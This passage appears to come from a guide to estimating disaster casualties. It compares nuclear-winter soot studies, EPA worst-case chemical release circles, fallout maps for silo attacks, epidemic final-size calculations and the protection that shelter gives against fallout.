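The soot factor is also uncertain. Wood might turn 0.2% to 2% of its mass into soot, and petroleum products 3% to 10%. In the mix that Toon's team used, wood makes up 83% of the fuel but only about 40% of the soot, while petroleum products make up a tenth of the fuel and nearly 30% of the soot. An analyst who estimates the total fuel correctly could still get the amount of soot badly wrong by assuming the wrong mix.

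The later climate studies settled on a round figure of 5 million tonnes of soot. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, put that amount into a climate model and found that its e-folding time in the stratosphere was 8.7 years.

They assumed a starting height for the soot instead of calculating one. According to Hess, they spread it evenly between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres to match simulations of the Hamburg firestorm and of a large forest fire near Chisholm, Alberta, in 2001. Over South Asia, this layer is still in the troposphere. The soot then reaches the stratosphere by self-lofting, in which it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, attribute much of the long cooling in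 their model to this process, which works especially well under the strong subtropical sun.

Starting all of the soot near the top of the troposphere is less cautious than it looks, because it ignores the smoke that plumes leave at every height as they rise. Toon's team called this starting layer conservative, and it does lie below the tops of the biggest simulated plumes. But the team also reported in the same paper that even plumes with tops well into the stratosphere leave a substantial fraction of their smoke lower down.

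### Five million tonnes against 0.2 million

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the height instead. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke for the same 100-bomb war. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, the vast majority of which stayed below 12 kilometres. The amount that rose higher is usually given as about 0.2 million tonnes, or 5%. They found no nuclear winter in any simulation, and no clear effect on global surface temperature after the first five years.

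They then ran a test much like the one in which the NRC put an old reactor release into its new model. They started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres and got effects similar to those in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore roughly agree on what soot at that height does to the climate, but disagree about how much soot would get that high.

The estimates of 5 million and 0.2 million tonnes differ by a factor of 25, nearly all of it due to lofting, the share of emitted soot that gets high. In the larger estimate, rain removes a fifth of about 6.3 million tonnes of emitted soot, leaving 5 million. In the smaller, 3.7 million tonnes are emitted and a little over 5% gets high. The amount emitted therefore differs by a factor of 1.7, and the share that gets high (80% against a little over 5%) by a factor of about 15.

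This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the 5 million tonnes starts out in the upper troposphere and not all of it reaches the stratosphere. In the simulations by Mills's team, 60% to 70% does so within a couple of weeks. That is 3 to 3.5 million tonnes, or 15 to 18 times the Los Alamos figure. But the soot in the Los Alamos run also disappears sooner, with an e-folding time of 4.2 years, against 8.4 years for the higher distribution in the same climate model. The total dimming over the years depends on both the mass of soot and how long it stays, so the shorter stay doubles the difference.

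The two figures for emitted soot are close partly by luck. The Los Alamos team didn't want to model an attack on a foreign city, and they had detailed building data for a suburb of Atlanta, so they simulated a fire there. The suburb contains far less fuel than a dense city, but the team also assumed that all the fuel that reacted in the fire turned into soot, when the real share for ordinary materials is a few per cent at most. Hess reports Robock and his colleagues' estimate of the suburb's fuel load. The 4% in the last column of the table below follows from these numbers if each gram of burned fuel becomes a gram of soot.

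| Quantity | Toon and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 100 | 100 |
| Area considered for each fire | 13 km² | 100 km² |
| Fuel per area | 28–35 g/cm² | 0.9 g/cm² |
| Fuel in all the areas | 410 million tonnes | 91 million tonnes |
| Share burned | 100% | about 4% |
| Soot per gram burned | 0.02 g | 1 g |
| Soot emitted, before rain | about 8 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |

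Both teams said they were modelling a worst case. Toon, Robock and Mills took this to mean a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column and draw in strong winds from all sides. Los Alamos took it to mean a mass fire with 400,000 points of ignition, no rubble to smother the flames, and all the burned fuel turned into soot. The last two assumptions err towards more soot, but Los Alamos also used a suburban fuel load, which does not. Its result is therefore an upper bound only for places with about as little to burn as the outskirts of Atlanta.

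### Robock's objections and the Los Alamos replies

In 2019, Robock and two colleagues published a comment on the Los Alamos paper, and the Los Alamos team (Reisner, Koo and colleagues) answered it in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. The exchange covers four points.

A firestorm needs at least about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Robock's team calculated that the Atlanta suburb Los Alamos had simulated held 0.91 grams per square centimetre over the whole area and only 0.14 in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion. Los Alamos responded with two new simulations. At 4 grams per square centimetre, the fires made about twice as much soot as before, and at 72 grams, about six times as much. Soot increased much less than fuel, which the Los Alamos team attributes to a shortage of oxygen, because an intense fire uses up oxygen faster than fresh air can supply it.

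Six times 3.7 million tonnes is about 22 million, far above Toon's figure. But Hess also reports the team's view that treating all the fuel as soot had overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Corrected for this, the fullest fuel load would yield between 0.2 and 2 million tonnes, before accounting for how high the soot rises. The reply is good on the amount of soot but less conclusive on lofting, since a hotter fire also sends its smoke higher.

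Strong wind prevents a firestorm by tilting the plume and pushing the fire along the ground. Robock's team thought the winds in Reisner and colleagues' simulation were too strong. Reisner and colleagues answered that their surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the maximum for a firestorm, which Hess gives as 3.6. By those numbers, the surface wind was too weak to prevent a firestorm.

**Heat released by clouds.** When moist air rises above a fire, its water vapour condenses and freezes, which releases heat and drives the plume higher. The Los Alamos simulation left this out because it used a dry, stable atmosphere. The team agrees that the effect needs more research, but adds that rain from the same clouds may remove more than the 20% of the soot that the other group assumed. Both effects are real, and nobody has yet worked out how they balance for a city.

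**Length of the simulation.** The simulated fire ran for 40 minutes. The Los Alamos argument for this length is that thin fuels such as paper burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise high, while furniture and timber smoulder later and their soot stays lower. At Hiroshima, the bomb exploded at 8:15 am, the fires took about half an hour to become widespread, and the firestorm lasted from 11 am to 3 pm. A 40-minute simulation starting at the explosion would have ended two hours before the firestorm began, so the argument holds only if a modern city burns differently from Hiroshima.

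The answer therefore depends on whether a concrete city can produce a firestorm. Reisner and colleagues accept that their simulation didn't produce one. They consider a firestorm unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan, where the blast would knock down concrete buildings and bury the fuel under rubble. Toon's team argues that the fuel is in the contents of buildings, not in their frames. If each floor holds 1.9 grams of fuel per square centimetre, four-storey blocks covering just over half of the ground would reach the firestorm threshold of 4 grams per square centimetre. It is unclear whether those contents would burn after the building has fallen on them. The National Academies committee describes the burning of rubble as poorly understood, and notes that a blast can blow out flames but also start new fires.

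### What the Livermore study adds

A third group, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, varied the fuel and the weather and used a model of the fire plume to calculate how high the soot rose. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) found that if the fires burn 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain soon removes the soot and the global climate doesn't respond. If 100 fires each burn 16 grams per square centimetre and resemble the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reaches the stratosphere and cools the surface. The effect on sunlight then lasts about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

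In the Livermore runs, the fires emit 5 million tonnes of soot and the plume model doesn't remove any of it by rain, so the study tests lofting but not the amount of soot. Its lofting results agree with Los Alamos for a place with 1 gram of fuel and with Toon's group for a place with 16 grams. If the group's fuel estimates are cut by a half to two thirds, 16 grams is near the top of the remaining range.

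A higher fuel load increases the amount of soot and also the share lofted, because a hotter fire has a taller plume. An analyst who multiplies a high fuel load by a lofting share from a different fire treats two linked quantities as independent.

A middle value is also misleading. If there is an even chance of firestorms, the average of 5 million and 0.2 million tonnes is 2.6 million, which neither group expects. It's better to give both outcomes and the probability of firestorms. For this war, 5 million tonnes is a fair choice for a reasonable worst case, but it isn't a bounding estimate, since Toon's own inputs give 6.6 million.

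### Later reviews and models

The National Academies committee found good evidence that intense fires can send material to the top of the troposphere and beyond, but it also found that existing models often can't predict the height of a plume from a burning city. The fire's size, shape and heat output change from minute to minute and are poorly known, and most plume models don't represent moisture, cloud physics and rain properly. The committee calls the removal of soot by rain "a major unknown". This removal depends on the size and shape of the particles, the organic material that coats them and the height at which they start. The committee asks researchers to run their models over a range of starting heights, amounts and compositions instead of relying on one simple starting height.

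Most newer simulations still don't test how soot reaches the layer where they release it. Cheung and colleagues simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia, but started it in the same layer as earlier studies. They did test what happens next, and found that more than two thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. The amount above that height peaked at 2 million tonnes when they released 12 million, and at 5.2 million when they released 24 million. Doubling the soot multiplied this peak by 2.6 because thicker soot absorbs more sunlight, which helps it rise.

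These shares, 17% and 22%, are well below the 60% to 70% in the simulations by Mills's team. The difference may come partly from the setting, because the weak January sun over Russia and the northern United States would lift the soot less than the sun over South Asia. It may also come partly from the model, which represents the stratosphere coarsely. In either case, applying one study's lofting share to another war would be a mistake.

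The range of estimates for how long soot stays high in the atmosphere has also widened. Mills's team estimated 8.7 years and cited earlier estimates of 4 to 6.5, while Cheung's team estimated 3 to 4. The University of Exeter's press release *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports climate effects lasting about six years in the UK's climate model, but gives no figure for the soot. Modeling choices can shorten or lengthen these estimates. Both the Mills and the Los Alamos simulations treat soot as attracting water from the start, which hastens its removal by rain. They also keep the particles from clumping together, which probably makes the soot stay up too long, because larger particles fall faster.

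### Checking the models against real smoke

In early 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. Carl Sagan, an astronomer who had worked on the original nuclear winter studies, was among those who had warned before the war that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke did not rise that high. Toon and colleagues report that observers found it within the boundary layer, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is typically a kilometre or two deep.

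The error was in the estimated share of smoke that would rise high into the air. A weak, scattered source of heat doesn't push smoke very high, however black the smoke is. Each burning well gave off about 300 megawatts, and the wells stood roughly a kilometre apart, so the fires released about 300 watts per square metre. Toon's team estimates that the Hiroshima fires released about 170,000 watts per square metre, more than 500 times as much.

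The Kuwait oil fires tell us little about how high smoke from a firestorm would rise, although people sometimes cite them as a refutation of nuclear winter. They showed that black smoke doesn't rise high just because there is a vast amount of it. But a model that calculates smoke height from the fire's heat would have predicted the height in Kuwait correctly, and the same kind of model predicts that smoke from an intense city fire would rise much higher. The Kuwait fires are more relevant to the Los Alamos scenario, in which the city burns as scattered or smouldering fires.

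The heat of the 2017 forest fires in British Columbia, and the storm clouds that formed above them, carried smoke into the lower stratosphere, where it kept rising. Hess cites Yu and colleagues (2019), who tracked the plume as it rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres in two months. They attributed the climb to sunlight absorbed by soot, which made up only about 2% of the smoke. This is strong evidence for self-lofting, which had previously been supported mainly by simulations. Smoke from a city would probably contain more soot and so absorb more sunlight.

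The dispute is about whether smoke would get through the first 10 kilometres, since nobody disputes that it rises once it's high enough. Forest fires are a poor guide to how city smoke would behave in those first 10 kilometres. The 2001 Chisholm fire, which also reached the stratosphere, depended on an unusually unstable atmosphere. Forests also lack the collapsed concrete of a bombed city. And researchers study these fires because their smoke reached the stratosphere, so an analyst can't use them to estimate what share of a hundred fires, lit in whatever weather prevailed during a war, would do the same.

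Cheung and colleagues cite an estimate that the Australian fires of 2019 put 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2.5% was soot. That is about 22,000 tonnes of soot, a ninth of the low Los Alamos figure for a nuclear war. According to model calculations, it was enough to warm the southern stratosphere measurably for six months.

The closest precedents are the city fires of the Second World War, but no one measured their smoke in the stratosphere. Toon and colleagues estimate that the fires in Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki together might have lofted 5% as much smoke as their hypothetical war. Spread around the world, that smoke would have dimmed direct sunlight by about a third of one per cent, too little for the instruments of the 1940s to detect. The lack of any recorded cooling or smoke after those fires is therefore not evidence either way about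 lofting.

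## Counting the people exposed

The next factor in the chain is the number of people the material reaches. An analyst can count everyone who could be reached by some version of the event, or only the people a single event would reach. The first total can easily be ten times the second.

Suppose a plant has towns of 10,000, 40,000 and 150,000 people to its north, east and south, and open country to its west. The wind blows towards each side equally often, and a leak covers whichever side is downwind. In total, 200,000 people live where a leak could reach them. Leaks reach 50,000 people on average, and the worst reaches 150,000. No single leak reaches all 200,000, so that figure can't be the toll of one accident. It is still useful to an official who has to decide which households should know what the warning siren means.

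### The worst case in the US chemical rule

A US regulation, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), has produced thousands of counts of the first kind. It goes back to the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed nearly 4,000 people according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targets for Terrorists*. Any plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of one of 140 toxic or flammable substances must calculate what its worst-case release would do beyond its boundary.

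The owner has little freedom in choosing that worst case. For a toxic gas, the current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, prescribes these inputs:

- The release is the most that any single vessel or pipe holds, allowing for the plant's own limits on how full it may be.
- All of it escapes as gas within ten minutes, at ground level.
- The wind blows at 1.5 metres per second and the air is in stability class F, a very still condition in which the gas hardly mixes with the air around it. The owner may assume better weather only if local records show that conditions were always better during the previous three years.
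- The temperature is the highest daily maximum of those three years.
- The owner may count passive mitigation, such as a dike or an enclosure, if it would survive the accident and still work.
- The owner may not count active mitigation, which needs people, machinery or power. Automatic shut-off valves and water sprays are examples.

For the hypothetical plant with the fifty-tonne tank, this means a leak of 5 tonnes a minute, 25 times the rate from the pipe the forklift broke. The assumed weather is harsher than in any real hour, because it combines class F stability, which occurs at night, with the highest temperature, which occurs in the afternoon.

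Some companies wanted the EPA's worst case to give credit for active mitigation systems with backups, but the agency pointed out that explosions had destroyed the pipes that supply water for fighting fires. Other commenters wanted the worst case to assume that dikes and walls fail as well. The EPA considered that unrealistic for structures built to withstand a catastrophe, and it wanted to give plants a reason to build them.

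The owner then calculates how far the gas travels before it thins out to a set concentration, called the endpoint. For many substances, this is the highest concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or irreversible harm, or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves. The agency considered using a lethal concentration but rejected it as not protective enough. A person at the edge of the zone would therefore probably survive, though the concentration is higher closer to the plant.

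Finally, the owner draws a circle around the point of release, with the distance to the endpoint as its radius, and counts only the people who live inside it. The owner has to note any schools, hospitals, offices and parks in the circle but doesn't have to estimate how many people are in them, so the count can be too low for a plant beside a business district or a stadium.

### From the circle to the plume

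Gas travels downwind, so one leak covers a slice of the circle. If people live at the same density everywhere, the share of them in the slice equals its angle divided by 360 degrees. For a plume 20 degrees wide:

20 ÷ 360 = 1/18, or about 5.6%

If a million people live in the circle, about 56,000 of them are then in the plume. The second analyst of the invented plant put 6% of the town in the plume, which corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees.

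Real populations are not spread evenly. Suppose 100,000 people live in a circle around the release point, with 60,000 of them in a town that fills 40 degrees of it and the rest spread evenly around the other 320. A 20-degree plume that lies entirely within the town's arc covers 30,000 people, and one that misses the town covers 2,500. If all wind directions are equally likely, the average is still one eighteenth of the population, or about 5,600, because each resident is in the path of one eighteenth of the possible winds. The worst case here is more than five times that average, so one eighteenth should not be used to estimate it. Where the wind usually blows one way, the analyst should weight the directions by how often they occur.

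The wedge shape is a simplification that becomes doubtful at long range. Plants have to report distances of up to 25 miles. At 1.5 metres per second, gas needs about seven and a half hours to travel that far, and the wind rarely stays steady for that long. *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999), a National Safety Council guide written for the EPA's programme, warns against assuming that wind and turbulence stay constant, and describes estimates beyond six miles as particularly uncertain. A shifting wind could carry the gas over more than 20 degrees of the circle, though each person would then breathe less of it.

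### The alternative release

Most plants with neighbours inside the circle must also report an "alternative release", which has to be more likely than the worst case. Examples in the regulation include a split hose, a leaking valve and an overfilled tank. The owner may use typical local weather and count active mitigation that would survive the event. An owner without weather data can use the EPA's standard values, which are a wind of 3 metres per second and class D stability, in which gas mixes with the air much faster than in the worst-case weather.

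For an alternative release, the owner must choose an event that sends a hazardous concentration beyond the fence, if one exists. Most leaks never get that far, so an alternative release is more serious than an ordinary one. The EPA first called these "more likely" scenarios but changed the name because it thought the phrase suggested they were bound to happen.

The alternative release uses more realistic assumptions about quantity, weather and mitigation, but it still uses the circle. EPA's *Methods to identify affected populations* confirms that the owner counts residents in the affected area for both worst-case and alternative releases, and the regulation defines that area as a circle for both. Anyone who uses the alternative figure to be realistic still has to multiply it by the share of the circle that one plume would cover.

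### A million people in the circle

In 2005 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited EPA data from 2003 in which 123 plants had more than a million people inside their worst-case circles. The state totals in *RMP Facilities in the United States as of May 2005* (Shea, 2005), a Congressional Research Service memorandum, add up to 111 such plants, or 106 without those whose filings were out of date. More than a quarter were in Texas.

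The wording of these counts greatly affects what readers take from them. A witness before the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2005) said that more than a million people live in the vulnerable area around each of about 110 plants, which is accurate. The Center for American Progress' *Chemical Security 101* instead described people counted in this way as endangered, writing that 303 plants "endanger a total of 110 million people". The Nation's *Will the EPA Force Chemical Plants to Go Safe?* likewise said that one plant near Manhattan endangers more than 12 million. A release there would still be a terrible accident, but with a 20-degree plume and an even population density, it would cover about 670,000 people, not 12 million.

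A total for many plants is even further from the number of people a single event could expose. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2018) quotes a finding that almost 135 million people live in the zones around more than 3,400 plants. They would all breathe the gas only if every plant failed and every cloud spread in all directions at full strength.

Shea's memorandum explains that one release is unlikely to affect everyone in a circle, even in a worst-case accident, because the weather determines which way the gas goes. The effects on the people it reached would also vary, and the scenarios leave out anything that operators or emergency services might do.

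That same summer, Robert Stephan of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told Congress that an attack on the country's highest-risk plant would produce fewer than 10,000 potential deaths. If that plant has a million people in its circle, his estimate is less than a hundredth of the count. The width of the plume would account for a factor of about 18, and the remaining factor of 5 or 6 would have to come from people who survived breathing the gas or escaped it. This split is only a guess at how DHS got its figure. Without the working, the low figure deserves as much suspicion as a high one would. The Army Surgeon General's office had estimated in 2001 that an attack could kill or injure 2.4 million people, and later withdrew the report.

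### In defence of the circle

The EPA has a good reply to these criticisms. Nobody can predict when a tank will fail or which way the wind will be blowing, so a plan has to treat every direction as possible. Active systems may fail in the same accident. The circle therefore measures hazard, the stored chemical's capacity to do harm, rather than risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. The National Safety Council's guide points out that a well-run plant and a badly run one will have similar worst-case circles if they store the same amount of the same chemical.

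Some decisions depend on the hazard. Everybody in the circle has a reason to know about the tank, and a narrower zone would leave out people the next accident might reach. The EPA says it intended the worst case mainly to start a conversation between the plant and its neighbours, not as the main basis for emergency planning. The circle also serves as an upper bound for screening plants. The rule imposes only minimal duties if the circle contains no homes or public places and the plant has had no accident with effects outside the fence in the past five years.

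Some releases could reach beyond the circle, though. The GAO reported that some attacks could have worse consequences than the scenarios, although both the EPA and DHS thought the scenarios overstated the consequences of a release. The rule's scenario covers a release from only one vessel, for example, and an attacker might breach several.

Accident records give some idea of what usually happens. Cook, Guignet and colleagues (2026), in *Disproportionate Environmental Risks*, counted 2,275 reportable accidents at US plants under the rule from 2004 to 2019. Only one killed anybody outside the plant. Another 260 injured people outside, and the median number injured was one. But one accident injured or hospitalised 15,020 people, while the next highest figure was 111.

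These records show that the circle predicts a typical accident very badly, though the EPA never claimed that it predicted one. They are much weaker evidence about the rare release that the rule describes, because a disaster that strikes somewhere in the country once in fifty years on average would be absent from a sixteen-year record about 73% of the time. Bhopal and the accident with 15,020 casualties show that a single release can reach thousands of people.

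### Fallout on 365 different days

The same problem arises on a continental scale with nuclear fallout. The United States keeps land-based missiles in 450 underground silos. An attacker trying to destroy them would explode warheads at or near the ground, drawing up soil and debris that become radioactive and drift downwind.

Many older studies of an attack on U.S. missile silos used average seasonal winds, according to Princeton researcher Sébastien Philippe's Scientific American article *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack on U.S. Nuclear Missile Silos?* The average wind may rarely occur. If the wind blows hard to the north on half of all days and equally hard to the south on the other half, the average is no wind, and a model that uses it would always drop the fallout near the silos. It is better to calculate the result for each day's weather and then average the results.

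Philippe did this with the weather of 2021. Brown Institute's *Under the Nuclear Cloud* describes how he simulated the attack 365 times, followed the fallout across North America for 48 hours after each one, and added up the radiation that a person outdoors would receive over four days. On average, 1 to 2 million people died in the simulations, assuming that people could shelter for several days with food and water. Hoodline's *UW Scientist's Doomsday Maps Put Nuclear Fallout Clouds Over Wisconsin* (2026) gives a range from hundreds of thousands to millions of casualties, depending on the weather and on how well people shelter.

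The project also produced a much larger number. Philippe, quoted by tuzarapost in *Grim map shows the complete and utter devastation of a nuclear attack*, said that more than 300 million people would be at risk of lethal fallout "because of the great variability in wind directions". The Scientific American (2023) press release mentions maps of how fallout would shift with the weather, and another of the worst case for any location in North America. To make a worst-case map, an analyst finds the highest dose at each location across all 365 days.

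His statement is correct, and the map works like the chemical plant's circle. It combines the worst moments of many different days. One town's dose may come from a day in March and its neighbour's from a day in October, so no single day produces the whole map. Yet Nature World News (2023) headlined its account of the study with nuclear war wiping out 300 million people, and the post that quotes Philippe also gives a figure of up to 300 million people receiving a deadly dose, depending on the weather. The average is 1 to 2 million deaths, so 300 million is too high by a factor of 150 to 300.

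| Figure from the silo study | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average day | Count the deaths for each day's weather, then average | 1–2 million deaths |
| Range of outcomes | Vary the weather and the quality of shelter | Hundreds of thousands to millions |
| Worst dose at each place | Take each place's worst day, then combine the places | More than 300 million at risk |

The average belongs in an expected-harm calculation. For a worst case, the analyst should use a bad day that actually occurred and give its rank, such as the worst or tenth worst of the 365. One year is a fairly small sample, so another year might include a worse day. A county official can use the composite map to see whether local people might ever need shelter.

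The wind matters even more when there is only one explosion. With hundreds of targets spread over several states, a wind that spares one city may well hit another, so the total partly evens out. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) examined attacks on single underground bunkers and found that the wind's direction could change the number of casualties by a factor of 10 to 100. Turning the wind by 20 degrees either way changed the result more than twentyfold at one rural target, where casualties depend mostly on whether the plume crosses a town. Casualties varied less at the urban target, by up to a factor of 10, because there are people on every side of a bunker in a city.

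Wind forecasts don't solve this problem, because those made 12 to 24 hours ahead typically get the direction wrong by 30 to 50 degrees, according to the National Research Council. That is more than the 20 degrees that made such a difference at the rural target. After the Chernobyl accident, the main wind reversed direction within 18 hours. An analyst who reports casualties only for the forecast wind is therefore reporting one possible result from a very wide range. Sheltering changed casualties by a factor of 2 to 8, so at rural targets an error in wind direction could easily matter more than an error about whether people shelter.

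### How much of a population an epidemic reaches

People spread an epidemic, so wind direction does not determine who is exposed. Counting the entire population as infected gives a careless upper bound. The final-size equation, a standard formula in epidemiology, gives a better starting point.

It uses the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune yet. Let z be the share of the population that has caught the infection by the time the epidemic ends. If infected people meet everyone else at random, the equation follows in three steps:

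1. Each infected person has, on average, R0 contacts close enough to pass on the infection. If a share z of the population becomes infected, each member of the population receives R0 × z of these contacts on average, over the whole epidemic.
2. When random events happen to a person m times on average, the chance that none happens is exp(−m). The chance of escaping every infectious contact is therefore exp(−R0 z).
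3. The people who escape are the share 1 − z, so 1 − z = exp(−R0 z), or:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

The unknown z is on both sides, so the analyst solves the equation by trial. For R0 = 2.5, z is about 0.89. As a check, multiplying 2.5 by 0.89 gives about 2.2 infectious contacts per person. The chance of receiving none is exp(−2.2), or about 11%, which matches the share who escape infection.

People sometimes confuse this 89% with the herd immunity threshold, which is much lower. New infections start to decline once 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, or 60% for an R0 of 2.5. But many people are still infectious at that point, and they keep infecting others while the epidemic shrinks.

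The equation also requires that nobody starts out immune or changes their behaviour as the infection spreads. Even in an unmitigated epidemic, the result is usually too high because people don't mix at random.

### Uneven mixing

Some people meet dozens of others every day and some meet hardly anyone. People with many contacts catch the infection early and pass it on to many others, which drives the first weeks of growth. Once most of them have had it, those still uninfected are mainly people with few contacts, so the epidemic stops spreading sooner than the equation predicts.

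Suppose half the population has four times as many contacts as the other half, and the chance of meeting any given person is proportional to how many contacts that person has. With R0 still at 2.5, the epidemic infects 91% of the half with more contacts and 45% of the half with fewer. The overall share infected falls from 89% to 68%. The table shows the results for other values of R0.

| R0 | Share infected, random mixing | Share infected, half with four times the contacts |
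|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 68% |
| 4 | 98% | 82% |

The four-to-one split is invented, and an analyst would want survey data on who meets whom. It matters that R0 is the same in both columns because epidemiologists often estimate R0 from how fast cases grow at the beginning, when the busy people dominate, so the estimate already includes their influence. Anyone who uses that estimate in an equation that treats everybody as equally busy assumes that the quiet half will behave like the busy half.

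Households and circles of friends have a similar effect. An infected person keeps meeting the same few people, and contact with those who have already caught the infection adds no cases. These effects matter less for a very infectious disease, because even people with few contacts eventually meet somebody who has it.

### Separated populations and travel

The final-size equation applies to one connected population. If a country consists of ten equal towns with no travel between them, and the infection starts in one, it can reach at most 89% of that town, or 8.9% of the country. Applying 89% to the whole country overstates the infections tenfold.

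Very little travel is enough to undo this. Suppose each town has 100,000 people, so about 89,000 become infected in the first. If one in 10,000 of them visits the second town while infectious, it receives about nine infectious visitors. In the simplest model, each has a 60% chance (again 1 − 1/R0) of starting a large outbreak, so the chance that all nine fail to start one is about 0.03%. The second town therefore almost certainly has its own epidemic, which also infects about 89% of its people, but later.

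If one in 100,000 travels, the second town has about a 41% chance of an outbreak, and if one in a million does, the chance is about 5%. Separation therefore lowers the total only when travel is so rare that fewer than about one infectious person visits the other place during a whole epidemic. A remote island supplied by ship twice a year may meet that condition, at least for a short illness, but two towns linked by a commuter railway have far too much travel between them. Analysts should normally treat the towns in a modern country as connected.

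Uneven contacts still limit an epidemic that arrives through travel. People in the quiet half of the second town meet few others no matter how the infection got there, so with the four-to-one split, the epidemic there would also stop at about 68%.

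## Including shelter, disease control and other responses

An epidemic infects 68% or 89% of a population only if everybody carries on as usual. In practice people stay at home when their neighbours fall ill, just as they shut the windows when they smell gas. The last factor in the chain covers all of these responses. To replace the 1 of the unmitigated case with a realistic value, the analyst lists the available responses and estimates four things about each:

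1. what share of people use it;
2. how soon they start;
3. how much harm it prevents when people use it properly;
4. whether it still works after the event has done its damage.

In the best estimate for the first invented plant, shelter reduced exposure by 70%. Suppose that only 80% of the people in the plume hear the siren and get indoors in time, that 90% of those have a house with intact windows, and that such a house prevents 70% of the harm. Shelter then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the harm, and the estimate rises from 360 deaths to about 600. If some residents also drive away, the analyst must first remove them from the sheltering group to avoid counting the same prevented deaths twice.

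### The dose from fallout, outdoors and indoors

Nuclear fallout is a good case to work through, because its radiation weakens in a predictable way. The standard rule is that the dose rate falls as time to the power −1.2:

dose rate at hour t = R × t^(−1.2)

Here R is the dose rate one hour after the explosion. Each sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate about tenfold, so a place with 300 roentgens an hour at hour 1 has about 29 at hour 7. (A roentgen measures gamma radiation in air.) Adding up the dose between two times t₁ and t₂ gives:

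dose = 5 × R × (t₁^(−0.2) − t₂^(−0.2))

If R is 300, a person who stands outdoors from hour 1 to hour 24 is exposed to 5 × 300 × (1 − 0.5296), or about 706 roentgens.

The protection factor is the dose outdoors divided by the dose inside a shelter, so a factor of 10 cuts the dose to about 71 roentgens. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Response Planning* (2009) lists factors of about 2 for a car, 2 to 3 for a wooden house, 10 to 20 for a basement and 100 for the upper storeys of an apartment block. Walls and earth block some of the radiation, and distance from the fallout particles on the ground and roof weakens the rest. Broken windows make little difference because the main danger is radiation from outside, not inhaled dust.

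| What the person does from hour 1 to hour 24 | Dose in roentgens |
|---|---|
| Stays outdoors | 706 |
| Spends the first hour outdoors, then shelters at a factor of 10 | 245 |
| Shelters at a factor of 3 throughout | 235 |
| Shelters at a factor of 10 throughout | 71 |
| Shelters at a factor of 40 throughout | 18 |

The laboratory treats one roentgen as roughly one rad, the unit of absorbed dose. By its figures, 50 rads kills no healthy adults who go without medical treatment, 200 rads kills about 5%, 300 rads kills 30–50%, and 600 rads kills 95–100%. With treatment, about half die at 600 rads. The person outdoors would therefore almost certainly die without treatment, while the person in the basement would very probably live and might not feel ill.

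Reaching a good basement an hour late is about as bad as spending the whole day in a flimsy house, because no shelter can undo the 194 roentgens from that first hour outdoors. The example is also milder than many real cases, since it assumes the fallout arrives one hour after the explosion. If it arrives after fifteen minutes, the same rule adds about 480 roentgens outdoors by the one-hour mark.

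The −1.2 rule applies to bombs, not reactors. *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, explains that most of the radioactive material from a bomb is short-lived, unlike the material a damaged power plant releases. Using the rule for a reactor accident would make a day indoors look far more effective than it is.

### How many casualties shelter averts in a city

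American government laboratories have calculated the effect of shelter across whole cities if terrorists exploded a ten-kiloton nuclear bomb at ground level. The calculations use estimates of the range of protection that buildings offer in each census tract (a small district). *Key Planning Factors* (2011), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, covers Washington, and *Analysis of Sheltering and Evacuation Strategies for a Chicago Nuclear Detonation Scenario* (Brandt and Yoshimura, 2011), from Sandia National Laboratories, covers Chicago. Both count only people whom fallout kills or makes ill, and leave out those in the areas with the worst blast damage.

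| Where people spend the first days | Washington casualties | Chicago casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody outdoors | 130,000 | about 100,000 |
| Everybody at a protection factor of 10 | 8,000 | about 8,600 |
| Everybody in the buildings actually nearby | about 2,600 | about 3,600 |

Shelter in existing buildings prevents 96–98% of the fallout casualties. This is more than a uniform protection factor of 10 would prevent, because both cities have many large brick and concrete buildings. The protection factors may be too low, since the Livermore team reports that modern calculations often give higher values than the Cold War ones.

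The 130,000 figure is for people who stay outdoors for four days after a nuclear explosion, which is unrealistic. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warns that it is "the absolute worse case" for comparing strategies, not an estimate of likely casualties. The difference between the rows shows how much protection the buildings can provide, not how many lives a warning campaign would save, because many people would be indoors and stay there without one.

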